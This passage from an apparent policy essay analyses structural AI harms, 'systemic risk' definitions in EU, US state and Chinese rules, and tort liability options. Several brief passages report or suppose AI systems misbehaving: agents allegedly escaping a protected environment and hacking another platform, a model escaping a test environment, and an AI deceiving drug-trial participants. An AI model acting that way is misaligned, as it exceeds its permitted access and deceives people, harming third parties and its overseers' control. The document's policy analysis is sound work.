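Some researchers think that harms of this kind could eventually cause humanity to lose control of its future permanently, even if no AI system seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to do what people want, and those that keep relying on people lose out to competitors that use AI. These changes can reinforce one another. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies may have less to fear from unemployed citizens.

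*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative case, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks, until an event it would once have survived causes it to collapse.

The market studies support only the early steps of these arguments. They show that separate decisions to use AI can harm people who had no part in them, and that evaluations of single users can miss this harm. However, the measured harms were modest, at a few cents a litre or a simulated loss of 1 per cent, and employers on Freelancer.com found another signal within months. Both theories depend on such adjustments failing across many institutions at once, which none of these studies tested. The World Internet Conference's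 *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes structural effects as "gradually accumulating" in employment and education, but says that the conditions that could trigger an existential catastrophe are still poorly understood. Without knowing those conditions, nobody can calculate how close a society is to collapse.

Some AI safety researchers doubt that gradual disempowerment would happen if developers learned to make AI systems reliably do what their users want. People could then ask their systems to warn them that they were losing influence, and to help them resist. Experiments by Paliskara and colleagues give this view mixed support. Teams in which each agent served one user did worse than a single agent serving everyone, which suggests that it is not enough for each system to do what its user wants. But appointing a lead agent or giving clearer instructions closed much, and sometimes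 all, of the gap. In a whole society, people would first have to agree on who gives those instructions.

Another objection is that people can keep their influence without working, as pensioners do through their savings and votes. This is true as long as governments protect property and hold fair elections. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less committed to both once they no longer depend on their citizens' work. A fall in wages' share of national income would be weak evidence for their theory, because that share also changes for other reasons. Stronger evidence would be that governments paid less attention to voters as revenue from taxes on wages declined.

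Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but by the time they have proof, the damage may already be serious. For harms that build up slowly, the World Internet Conference recommends continuous monitoring and early adjustments. Freelancer.com, for instance, could track how often workers without reviews get their first job, since these workers have the most to lose when employers stop trusting cover letters.

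## What current AI laws and company frameworks cover

Economists could measure how pricing software affected German petrol margins because a fuel law requires every station to report its prices. AI laws rarely produce this kind of evidence, because they require each company to examine its own model or service and make no one responsible for combining the results.

Some AI laws and company frameworks use the term "systemic risk". In practice the term has at least three meanings, though it sounds as if it should cover the combined effect of many uses.

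### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

The Bank for International Settlements defines systemic risk in finance as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the wider economy (quoted in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" only for the most advanced general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. The risk must be specific to their "high-impact capabilities", have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the businesses and customers that depend on the model.

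In the *International AI Safety Report*, systemic risks come from widespread deployment, whatever the model's abilities.

The same case can be systemic under one of these meanings but not another. A leading model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen poses a systemic risk under the AI Act, but the *International AI Safety Report* would class this as misuse. The flood of AI-written job applications fits the report's meaning but probably not the Act's, because much less capable models can also write cover letters. A financial regulator would have no reason to call either case systemic unless it threatened banks or markets.

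### The main rules compared

The table compares the main rules by what a company must assess, what triggers the duty, who has it and how much harm counts. Besides the AI Act, it includes the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which covers online platforms, and two American state laws on advanced AI models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

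| | What is assessed | Trigger | Who bears the duty | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | One general-purpose model | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | The model's provider | Significant impact on the EU market; no figure |
| Digital Services Act | One platform or search engine | 45 million monthly users in the EU | The company that runs it | Actual or foreseeable negative effects; no figure |
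| SB 53 | A developer's frontier models | Training a frontier model; for the fullest duties, also revenue above $500 million | The developer | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | The developer | As in SB 53 |
| Companies' own frameworks | Usually one model | Thresholds the company sets | The company | Mostly severe or catastrophic harm, as the company defines it |
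| China's rules on algorithms and generative AI | One service | Offering the service; extra duties if it can sway public opinion | The service's provider | No figure |

None of these makes a company count the effects of its competitors' products along with its own.

### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. A provider that doesn't sign the code has to show the European Commission that it has another adequate way of complying.

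The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that deals with systemic risk, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents that a model helps to cause; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. All except loss of control are mainly about misuse.

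Signatories must also look for other risks, and the code gives examples to consider, including the concentration of power and threats to economic security and democratic processes. A provider compiles a list, examines how each risk might arise, and decides which ones are systemic. It must consider how many people and businesses use the model and how the model interacts with other AI systems, so a conscientious provider could find a structural hazard this way.

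In the earlier example, harm grows with the square of the number of sales agents. If two providers each supplied the model behind 50 of the 100 agents and examined only their own customers, each would estimate $50 million of wasted staff time. Their estimates would add up to $100 million, half of the true total, because neither would include the extra messages that one provider's agents provoke from the other's. Both providers could also reasonably leave the problem out of their reports, since less advanced models can send sales messages too.

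The code lists other features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic. One is that the risk grows with a model's reach, which is true of many structural hazards. Another is that a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm. This applies to terrorism, but not to harm caused by thousands of job applicants who each do almost no damage.

In a recital (an explanatory passage that accompanies the Act), the European Union mentions bias, disinformation and an event that sets off a "chain reaction" affecting a whole city or field of activity. This list is broader than the code's four named risks, though a chain reaction still begins with a particular event.

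The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Its AI Office can supervise models on the market and impose fines. Schwab and colleagues found that it was the only evaluation body in their survey that could act on its own findings. They also report that a recent revision of EU digital law removed the Commission's power to make a code binding on everyone, so the most detailed rules apply only to companies that sign. They discuss criticism from the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against the leading developers politically fragile.

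It is also unclear how far the Act covers models before release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, yet Article 55 covers risks from a model's development. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Act covers an unreleased model that escapes from a test environment.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which is not mainly about AI, is the clearest exception to the focus on accidents and misuse. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and again before they add features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These assessments must cover risks from how people use the service as well as from its design, so a platform must do more than show that its software works.

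Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, which reproduces the text, shows that the threshold is low. Any actual or foreseeable negative effect on elections, public debate or public health counts, though consequences for a person's physical and mental well-being must be serious. The company must then take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it finds, and publish its assessment and an independent audit.

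The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, summarised a year of these assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines in July. The board lists recommendation systems that maximise time spent on a platform among the risks to children, because they can lead to compulsive use. It also points out that a business model built on engagement can push a company towards harmful designs. A recommendation system that keeps teenagers scrolling is working as intended, without any user misusing it.

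Many such harms are still closer to what Hoffmann calls integration harm than to a structural hazard, because one platform could reduce them by changing its own design. They become structural when a platform that makes those changes loses users and advertisers to its rivals. The Act helps with that problem by giving every very large platform the same duty, although each company chooses its own remedies and smaller platforms are exempt.

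Each assessment also covers only one service. If a teenager spends an hour and a half a day on each of four platforms, no company assesses the full six hours. The board could combine the companies' evidence. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the board's first report, finds that it covered only risks that had already materialised and did not examine how common they were across services or countries. Both omissions are serious for harms that build up slowly. The board's second report describes what companies are doing but does not yet identify good practice.

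### California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the term "catastrophic risk" instead of "systemic risk" and define it much more narrowly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses of "more than one billion dollars", and requires the harm to arise "from a single incident". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, has the same thresholds and single-incident requirement.

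Suppose AI agents acting without supervision commit 60 unconnected thefts of $20 million each. The total is $1.2 billion, but no single theft comes near the threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have gone a little further. It covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", though with a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That wording might have let a regulator add up the thefts if they had belonged to one scheme. It would not have let a regulator add up the harm from thousands of separate decisions by people who had never met.

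Even an enormous accident may fall outside SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both cover an accident only if the model also did one of three things: gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A power-grid agent that overloads a line because nobody told it about maintenance has done none of these, however much the blackout costs.

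Developers must also report some smaller incidents, such as a loss of control that injures one person. California gives them 15 days after discovering an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. The governor signed the New York amendments on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026), and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

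Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes needed to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but it is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of the state's AI law in its annual reports, which start in 2028, so it could propose counting related incidents together.

### Companies' own frameworks

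Leading AI companies began publishing safety frameworks before any law required them. A framework usually sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and describes the precautions the company will take when a model reaches them. The company may present its evidence that it has met its own standard as a safety case.

SB 53 turned these voluntary promises into legal duties for large developers. They must publish a framework, follow it and avoid materially false statements about whether they have done so. The RAISE Act will require the same. Each company still sets its own thresholds. This gives it a reason to promise less, because a regulator can penalise it for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one.

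Both state laws define these frameworks as plans for managing catastrophic risk, so a company can comply without mentioning structural hazards. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan explicitly excluded those hazards. The EU code is broader because it requires companies that sign it to cover every systemic risk they identify, but its risk levels should preferably be based on what a model can do. For a hiring market, the number of applicants who use the model would be a more useful measure, because it can rise from almost none to nearly all without any change in the model's abilities.

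### China

China regulates AI mainly through rules for particular kinds of service. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms forbid designs that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They also require companies that assign work by algorithm, such as delivery platforms, to protect workers' pay and rest. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if their public services could sway opinion or mobilise people.

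Like the Digital Services Act, the 2022 rules can apply when an algorithm works as its owner intended. They also bind competing delivery companies equally, which matters if a company that gave its riders more time would lose customers to faster rivals. But they apply to each provider's algorithm separately, so they would be hard to use against a harm that several acceptable algorithms caused together.

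A November report from the World Internet Conference, with contributors from many Chinese companies and universities, treats "Social Cognition and Structural Risks" as a separate category. The report does not represent any government's position and has no legal force. Its review of 24 countries found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses. If officials seldom hear about individual failures, they probably also lack figures on harms that occur without any failure.

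### What two surveys of AI rules found

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on assessing systemic risk in 20 jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and South Korea. They found at least one such rule in 16. Only four had made any of these rules legally binding, and only the EU's and South Korea's binding rules applied to the companies that build the models. Fewer than a quarter of the rules required anyone to send the assessment results to a named authority.

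Schwab and colleagues counted 21 provisions that named risks to fundamental rights and 15 that named harm to democracy or manipulation of society. Loss of control and weapons of mass destruction each appeared in 11, and concentration of power in five. Some provisions named several risks, so the counts overlap, but the rules were not mainly about catastrophes. The counts may also understate the attention to slow harms, because the researchers excluded rules about consequences too small to disrupt a sector or cause a serious incident.

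The best example of a public body looking at the whole market is Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. In 2024 it committed to monitoring partnerships between AI companies to understand how the market for general-purpose models is structured. No single company could supply that information from its own records. The commitment binds only the authority and puts no new duty on AI companies.

The survey left out the United States. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 U.S. federal documents dated up to 20 January 2026. These include bills that Congress had not passed, so the figures show what interests federal policymakers rather than what the law requires. A document counted as detailed only if it described specific measures, usually in at least a paragraph.

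| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
| Interacting AI agents | 9 | 1 |

Federal policymakers have noticed competitive pressure, one of the main causes of structural hazards, but seldom say what to do about it. Hung and colleagues conclude that the gaps tend to be where harms are technically or politically complex, are "indirect or cumulative", or have no one clearly responsible for them.

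A language model did the sorting, and the researchers had compared such models with human reviewers on only six documents. The collection also leaves out most general laws, such as competition and banking law, which may cover some of the same harms. The low counts are therefore stronger evidence about AI policy than about American law as a whole.

The surveys and the laws suggest that critics are partly right that laws on "systemic" AI risk really cover large accidents and misuse. The criticism fits the four risks that the EU code names, but not the Digital Services Act or many of the non-binding rules that Schwab and colleagues found. The laws differ much more in which subjects they cover than in whether anybody adds up the harm. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's and the EU's reporting rules that found no mechanism for combining related incidents when each is too small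 to report.

### The case for a narrow scope

Narrow laws are easier to obey and enforce. A court can establish whether a developer published its framework or reported an incident within 15 days, but it would struggle to decide whether that developer had done enough about falling demand for office workers when thousands of other companies had chosen not to hire. A developer may also know little about how its customers use its model, and may have less influence over those customers than the customers' competitors do.

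The experts who led the drafting of the EU code wanted its duties to apply to only five to 15 companies and to risks specific to the most advanced models. They warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the AI Act's computing threshold, which would leave the AI Office's small staff less time for each one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a first step while the federal debate was stalled. Under the law, developers disclose more now, and legislators can use that evidence to write later rules.

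That argument is weaker for structural hazards, because disclosure produces evidence only about the risks it covers. Legislators could not learn from ten years of reports on biological weapons whether AI had made it harder for newcomers to find work.

A clear duty can also cover harms short of catastrophe. Regulators can check whether a platform has 45 million users at least as easily as whether a model took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The weakness of the Digital Services Act lies more in how little it specifies about what a good assessment contains. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* warns that the Act's list of broad and ambiguous topics could cover a huge range of policy issues. A company can write a long report on such topics without giving a regulator anything to check.

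A law could instead require each large provider to report a simple figure, such as the number of job applications its tool helped to write each month. A provider that failed to report the figure would be breaking the law, and nobody would need to prove that it had harmed a particular applicant. A labour ministry could compare the total across providers with the number of vacancies. Providers would object to the cost and to revealing how popular their products are, and the total would miss applications written with models that people run on their own computers. The ministry could still use it to detect a surge in applications as it was building up.

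## What liability can and cannot do

A labour ministry could use a monthly count of AI-written job applications to spot a problem, but the count would not compensate anyone who had lost out. People who want compensation usually turn to tort law, which lets someone who suffers harm sue whoever caused it. The risk of being sued also gives companies a reason to take care. Tort law works fairly well for both compensation and prevention when the harm is an accident, but badly when thousands of people cause the harm together, although judges have found some ways to deal with such cases.

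### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, people pay for the harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that reasonable care includes any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

In the power-grid example, the extra software prevents $45,000 of the agent's $50,000 expected loss each year. If the software costs $20,000 a year, a utility without it is negligent and owes $50 million after a blackout that the software would have stopped. A utility that installs it owes nothing, even if a blackout happens.

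Under strict liability, the utility pays for every blackout its agent causes, however careful it was. It still installs the software, but it also bears the remaining $5,000 a year of expected damages. Suppose the agent saves the utility $22,000 a year. Running it safely costs $20,000 under negligence, so the utility keeps it. Strict liability raises that cost to $25,000, so the utility switches it off. This is the better result because the agent costs the utility and its neighbours more in total than it saves.

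Strict liability would also spare judges from having to decide what reasonable care means for a new and complicated technology, as the law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He adds that it gives companies a reason to invent better safety practices, because they pay for every accident, while negligence liability only pushes them to follow established ones.

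Most legal systems confine strict liability to a few areas, such as defective products and abnormally dangerous activities. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares frontier AI with two classic dangerous activities, keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite. A revised EU directive on defective products, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. Claimants must still show a defect, so the directive does little about harm from systems that work properly.

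### When liability works better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell identified four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability works best when companies know more than officials, because it lets the companies choose the precautions. A utility, for example, knows its own power lines better than a ministry does. Developers of the most advanced AI models have less of this advantage because, as Weil says, nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

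Liability gives a company less incentive to prevent damage that it couldn't pay for in full. Suppose a vendor worth $1 billion sells the model behind all 100 grid agents, and the shared flaw has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, but the vendor can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year. It will refuse a repair that costs $2 million a year, even though the repair would prevent more expected damage than it costs.

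The incentive also shrinks if victims don't sue. Everyone notices a blackout, and the agent's logs may show what went wrong, but a patient wrongly cleared by a flawed diagnostic model may never learn that software was involved. If only one such patient in five sues, the vendor pays a fifth of the cost of its errors.

A liability system incurs court costs only after something has gone wrong, while regulators have to pay for inspections of careful and careless companies alike. For a rare local blackout, then, liability does well on all four conditions. The shared flaw calls for regulation as well, because the vendor could never pay for the damage. Shavell's later paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that using both is generally best, since regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape suit or run out of money.

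### Where a claim over accumulated harm fails

To win a negligence case, a claimant normally has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law recognises. Suppose an applicant in the invented labour market still writes ten letters by hand. Her expected number of interviews has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02, and she sues one of the 999 rivals who bought the AI writing tool.

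**Duty.** People competing for a job have no general duty to protect one another's chances. Courts are also wary of awarding damages for financial loss without injury or property damage.

Sending 100 applications is reasonable when everyone else does it, so it doesn't breach a duty of care. Strict liability would remove the need to prove a breach, but it wouldn't apply here because the writing tool is neither defective nor abnormally dangerous.

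**Causation.** Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. If this rival had sent ten applications instead of 100, the claimant could have expected about 0.00002 more interviews. She would have to show that she probably lost an interview because of him, and she almost certainly did not. If she sued each of her 999 rivals, the losses calculated this way would add up to only a tenth of her actual loss, because each calculation assumes that the other 998 rivals keep using the tool.

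Under the test, a firm's contribution to the harm can also be exactly zero. In the version of the sales-agent model where inboxes become unusable at the sixty-first agent, any one of 100 firms could withdraw and inboxes would still be unusable. Courts make an exception when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. That exception is harder to apply to sales agents, because none of them could have done the damage alone.

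A developer may escape liability for a harm that everyone agrees it contributed to, because the causal chain is too long. Weil describes a scenario that is a good example of a structural hazard. Meta releases a model openly, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI, under pressure to hurry, releases a system that hurts someone. Weil thinks it implausible that a court would hold Meta liable.

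A court may not recognise a real harm as legal damage. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), Intel argued that a former employee had trespassed on its computers by sending critical emails to thousands of its staff. California's highest court disagreed, because the computers still worked and the time employees spent reading the emails was not damage to the computers. Firms flooded with messages from AI sales agents would face the same difficulty. Each sender would also have caused only a small part of the harm, and bringing thousands of such defendants into one case is much harder than combining thousands of claimants with small losses in a class action.

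### Cases that relax the causation test

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), two women alleged that they developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. Many companies had made DES, and neither woman could identify whose product her mother had taken. The Supreme Court of California ruled by four votes to three that courts could make each producer pay in proportion to its market share. If an injury cost $1 million, a company with 30 per cent of sales would owe $300,000.

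Richardson dissented in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, objecting that the women could recover large sums without proving that any of the defendants had probably harmed them. The companies could not prove that they had not, so he thought the ruling guaranteed that claimants would win on causation. The majority had limited its rule to cases where the defendants together held a substantial share of the market. In 1985 the Supreme Court of California ruled that one manufacturer with 10 per cent of national sales did not meet that standard. In 1988 it ruled that each company owes only its own share, so claimants bear the share of any company they cannot sue.

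The Sindell ruling solved the problem of an unknown culprit. It would suit an accident in which a patient knows that one of five flawed diagnostic models misread her scan but cannot find out which one her hospital used. With accumulated harm, investigators may know exactly who took part, but no participant did enough to be held liable.

Joint and several liability protects victims when some wrongdoers are hard to collect from. If two careless drivers cause one crash, an injured passenger can claim the full amount from either, and the driver who pays may then seek a contribution from the other. The rule could help someone hurt by an AI system whose vendor has gone bankrupt but whose operator has money. Many American states have restricted it, partly because a defendant with a small share of the blame can have to pay all the damages. It also applies only to defendants who are already legally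 responsible, so it does not help where breach or causation is missing. If it were applied to the sales agents anyway, one firm could owe $200 million for an agent that earned it $1 million.

Public nuisance law is better suited to accumulated harm. It covers unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a river or a road, and a court can order the people responsible to stop or clean up. Courts have long dealt with pollution from many small contributors. In *Woodyear v. Schaefer*, an 1881 Maryland case, a mill owner sued a butcher for draining blood into a stream that many others also polluted. The court held that the others' pollution was no defence.

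Modern courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld much of an order requiring three companies to pay for removing lead paint from older homes, although nobody had proved whose paint was in which house. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it did not think nuisance law covered making and selling a lawful product. An AI company would rely on the Oklahoma ruling, and could also argue that thousands of disappointed applicants have each suffered a private loss rather than damage to something public.

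### Paying by share of emissions

The most developed attempt to divide liability for an accumulated harm is a German climate case. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, lives below a glacial lake that might flood his property as the climate warms. He sued the energy company RWE for 0.38 per cent of the cost of protecting the property, matching RWE's share of global emissions. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* puts his claim at roughly €17,000, which implies a total cost of about €4.5 million.

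A court in Essen applied the but-for test and dismissed the claim against RWE in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the judges found no causation because the danger would have remained without RWE's emissions. RWE also argued that it had always run its plants lawfully and, according to Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025), that civil liability for lawful conduct would be contradictory. An appeal court in Hamm disagreed in 2017 and allowed the case to go on to evidence. Under the German Civil Code, a property owner can demand that someone who interferes with the property stop or pay to remove the danger, even if that person was not at fault.

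Lliuya lost in May 2025 because he could not prove that a flood threatened his property imminently enough (Knox, Ivor-Jones and Saint George, *RWE Case Establishes Legal Precedent for Corporate Climate Accountability Worldwide*, 2025). The judges nevertheless accepted his legal theory. They said large emitters may have to take preventive measures, and those who refuse may have to bear the cost "in proportion to their share of the emissions" (quoted in AFP, 2025). An emitter's contribution could be small as long as it was not negligible. But these remarks were not needed to decide the case, so they do not bind other courts (Morgan Lewis, *A German Court Goes Green?*, 2025).

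The ruling would help with AI because it deals with both the but-for test and the defence of lawful conduct. However, Lliuya had advantages that most people harmed by AI would lack. He owned a threatened property. A tonne of carbon dioxide also has much the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, and researchers can estimate how much each large company has emitted, but nobody keeps a comparable account of AI use. One applicant's share of a job market would probably be negligible, so the more promising defendants are companies whose tools write a large part of all applications.

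### The suit against five AI developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop five companies from building more powerful AI. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices.

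The plaintiffs argue that the companies' business practices create a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI that matches or surpasses humans, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

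Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023.

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want an injunction barring the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best at the time of filing. The injunction would also bar them from letting AI conduct or direct research into more capable systems on its own. By mid-November, no court had ruled on these claims and no defendant had filed a response.

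Most of the incidents in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) are accidents. In the most serious, hundreds of OpenAI's agents allegedly broke out of a protected environment in July and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI could have prevented that by itself. The plaintiffs also make a structural argument, that competition drives companies towards more capable systems. Suing five leading competitors together suits that argument, because an order against one company would leave its rivals free to take its place.

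An injunction also avoids the problem of dividing up damages, but it creates other problems. It would not bind developers outside the suit, such as those in China. The judge would need a way to measure whether one system is more capable than another, and the injunction might prevent a company that was behind in November from building a model as good as one its rival already sells. In a separate suit, Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesman made a related point about that suit, calling for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". A legislature could write such a rule more easily than a judge could.

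### Punitive damages and insurance

Some possible accidents would be too large for any company to pay for. The plaintiffs quote a November stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Weil calls such risks uninsurable. If a disaster would already bankrupt the developer, the threat of damages gives it no additional reason to prevent a larger one.

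His answer is to make developers pay after near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each of the 100 would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages, which go beyond the claimant's own loss.

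Existing law makes such awards difficult. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Weil's would be 200 times the ordinary damages. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and he prefers legislation because developers need to know the rules before they deploy a system.

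The calculation also gives the right incentive only if a near miss is certain to happen and reach court. If one such deployment in ten leads to a successful suit, the developer can expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, and the award would need to be ten times larger. The risk is also difficult to estimate. The award would fall to $200 million if the chance of catastrophe were 0.02 per cent and rise to $20 billion if it were 2 per cent, and current risk assessments are seldom precise enough to distinguish between these probabilities. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

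Weil concedes that the plan fails if catastrophes come without near misses. Companies might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits while leaving the larger danger in place. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted this objection and proposed weighting the award by how strongly the two risks are correlated. Measuring that correlation would be at least as hard as estimating the risk itself.

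Weil also wants the law to require liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer without an affordable policy or enough capital to insure itself could not deploy its system. This would give a cautious insurer a say in deployment and make the developer pay for risk before any harm occurred. But if Anthropic's warning is right, requiring full cover might amount to a ban on the strongest models. Lawmakers could cap the required cover at what insurers can afford, as the United States did for nuclear power in 1957. Weil opposes that compromise because it leaves the public to bear the worst losses.

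Weil's opponents, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation is in place. They worry that strict liability might hold back innovation and that court-made law changes too slowly. Weil answers that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. Both sides are mainly discussing accidents, and Weil himself writes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that liability cannot realistically address "structural harms or highly attenuated causal chains".

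### Structural hazards that tort law could reach

Weil's conclusion is a little too broad. Suppose several AI companies send crawlers, programs that copy web pages, to a public library's website. Each crawler makes a tolerable number of requests, but together they force the library to spend an extra $100,000 a year on servers. From its logs, the library can trace 45 per cent of the crawler traffic to one company, 30 per cent to another and 5 per cent to a third. Charging these companies for their shares of the traffic would recover $80,000, and the library would pay the other $20,000 because it cannot identify who sent the remaining crawlers.

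In 2000 a federal judge in California considered this kind of accumulation when he ordered Bidder's Edge to stop sending crawlers to the auction site eBay. The company's crawlers made no more than about 1.5 per cent of the requests eBay received, but the judge feared that if he allowed this, others would follow and together they might overload the site. Since *Intel v. Hamidi*, a claimant in California must show actual or threatened harm to the computers themselves. The library could probably show this if the crawlers slowed its servers.

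For other structural hazards, records of use would help less, because the claim fails for reasons besides attribution.

| Harm | What records could show | What would still block a claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI sales agents waste staff time | Each firm's share of messages | Lost reading time may not count as damage |
| AI-written applications crowd out other applicants | Each vendor's share of applications | Nobody has a legal right to an interview |
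| Lawful rent-setting software raises rents | The flats each program prices | Charging a higher price is not in itself a tort |
| Developers rush because rivals do | Who released what, and when | The chain of causes is too long |

Tort law is therefore most likely to reach a structural hazard when the hazard damages property or something the public owns in common, and when a few companies account for most of the use. Even then, a tax may be a better remedy. Weil favours one for climate change, because emissions are easy to measure and the harm is hard to trace to any one emitter. Good records of AI use would make some structural hazards similar in this respect, and a regulator could then charge each company without waiting for someone to sue.

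## Environmental law on cumulative impacts

A court deciding a claim for damages needs a defendant whose share of the harm is large enough to matter. An environmental regulator can start earlier, when a company applies for a permit, and consider how much more pollution a river or forest can withstand. Many countries require regulators to count the effects of other people's projects too. American agencies have used this method since the 1970s, so they have a long record of its successes and failures.

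### How a cumulative assessment works

A cumulative impact is the total effect of many activities on one thing that the law protects, such as a species, a river or a community's relationship with a place. Nelson (2025), in *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law*, calls the protected thing the "matter of concern".

Suppose a company wants to build a factory beside a lake where trout live. The assessor chooses the trout as the matter of concern, then sets the study's boundaries. These should depend on what is at risk, so she includes every farm and town that drains into the lake, even those in the next county, and looks ten years ahead. She also uses old water samples and catch records to work out a baseline, the conditions against which she will measure the factory's effect.

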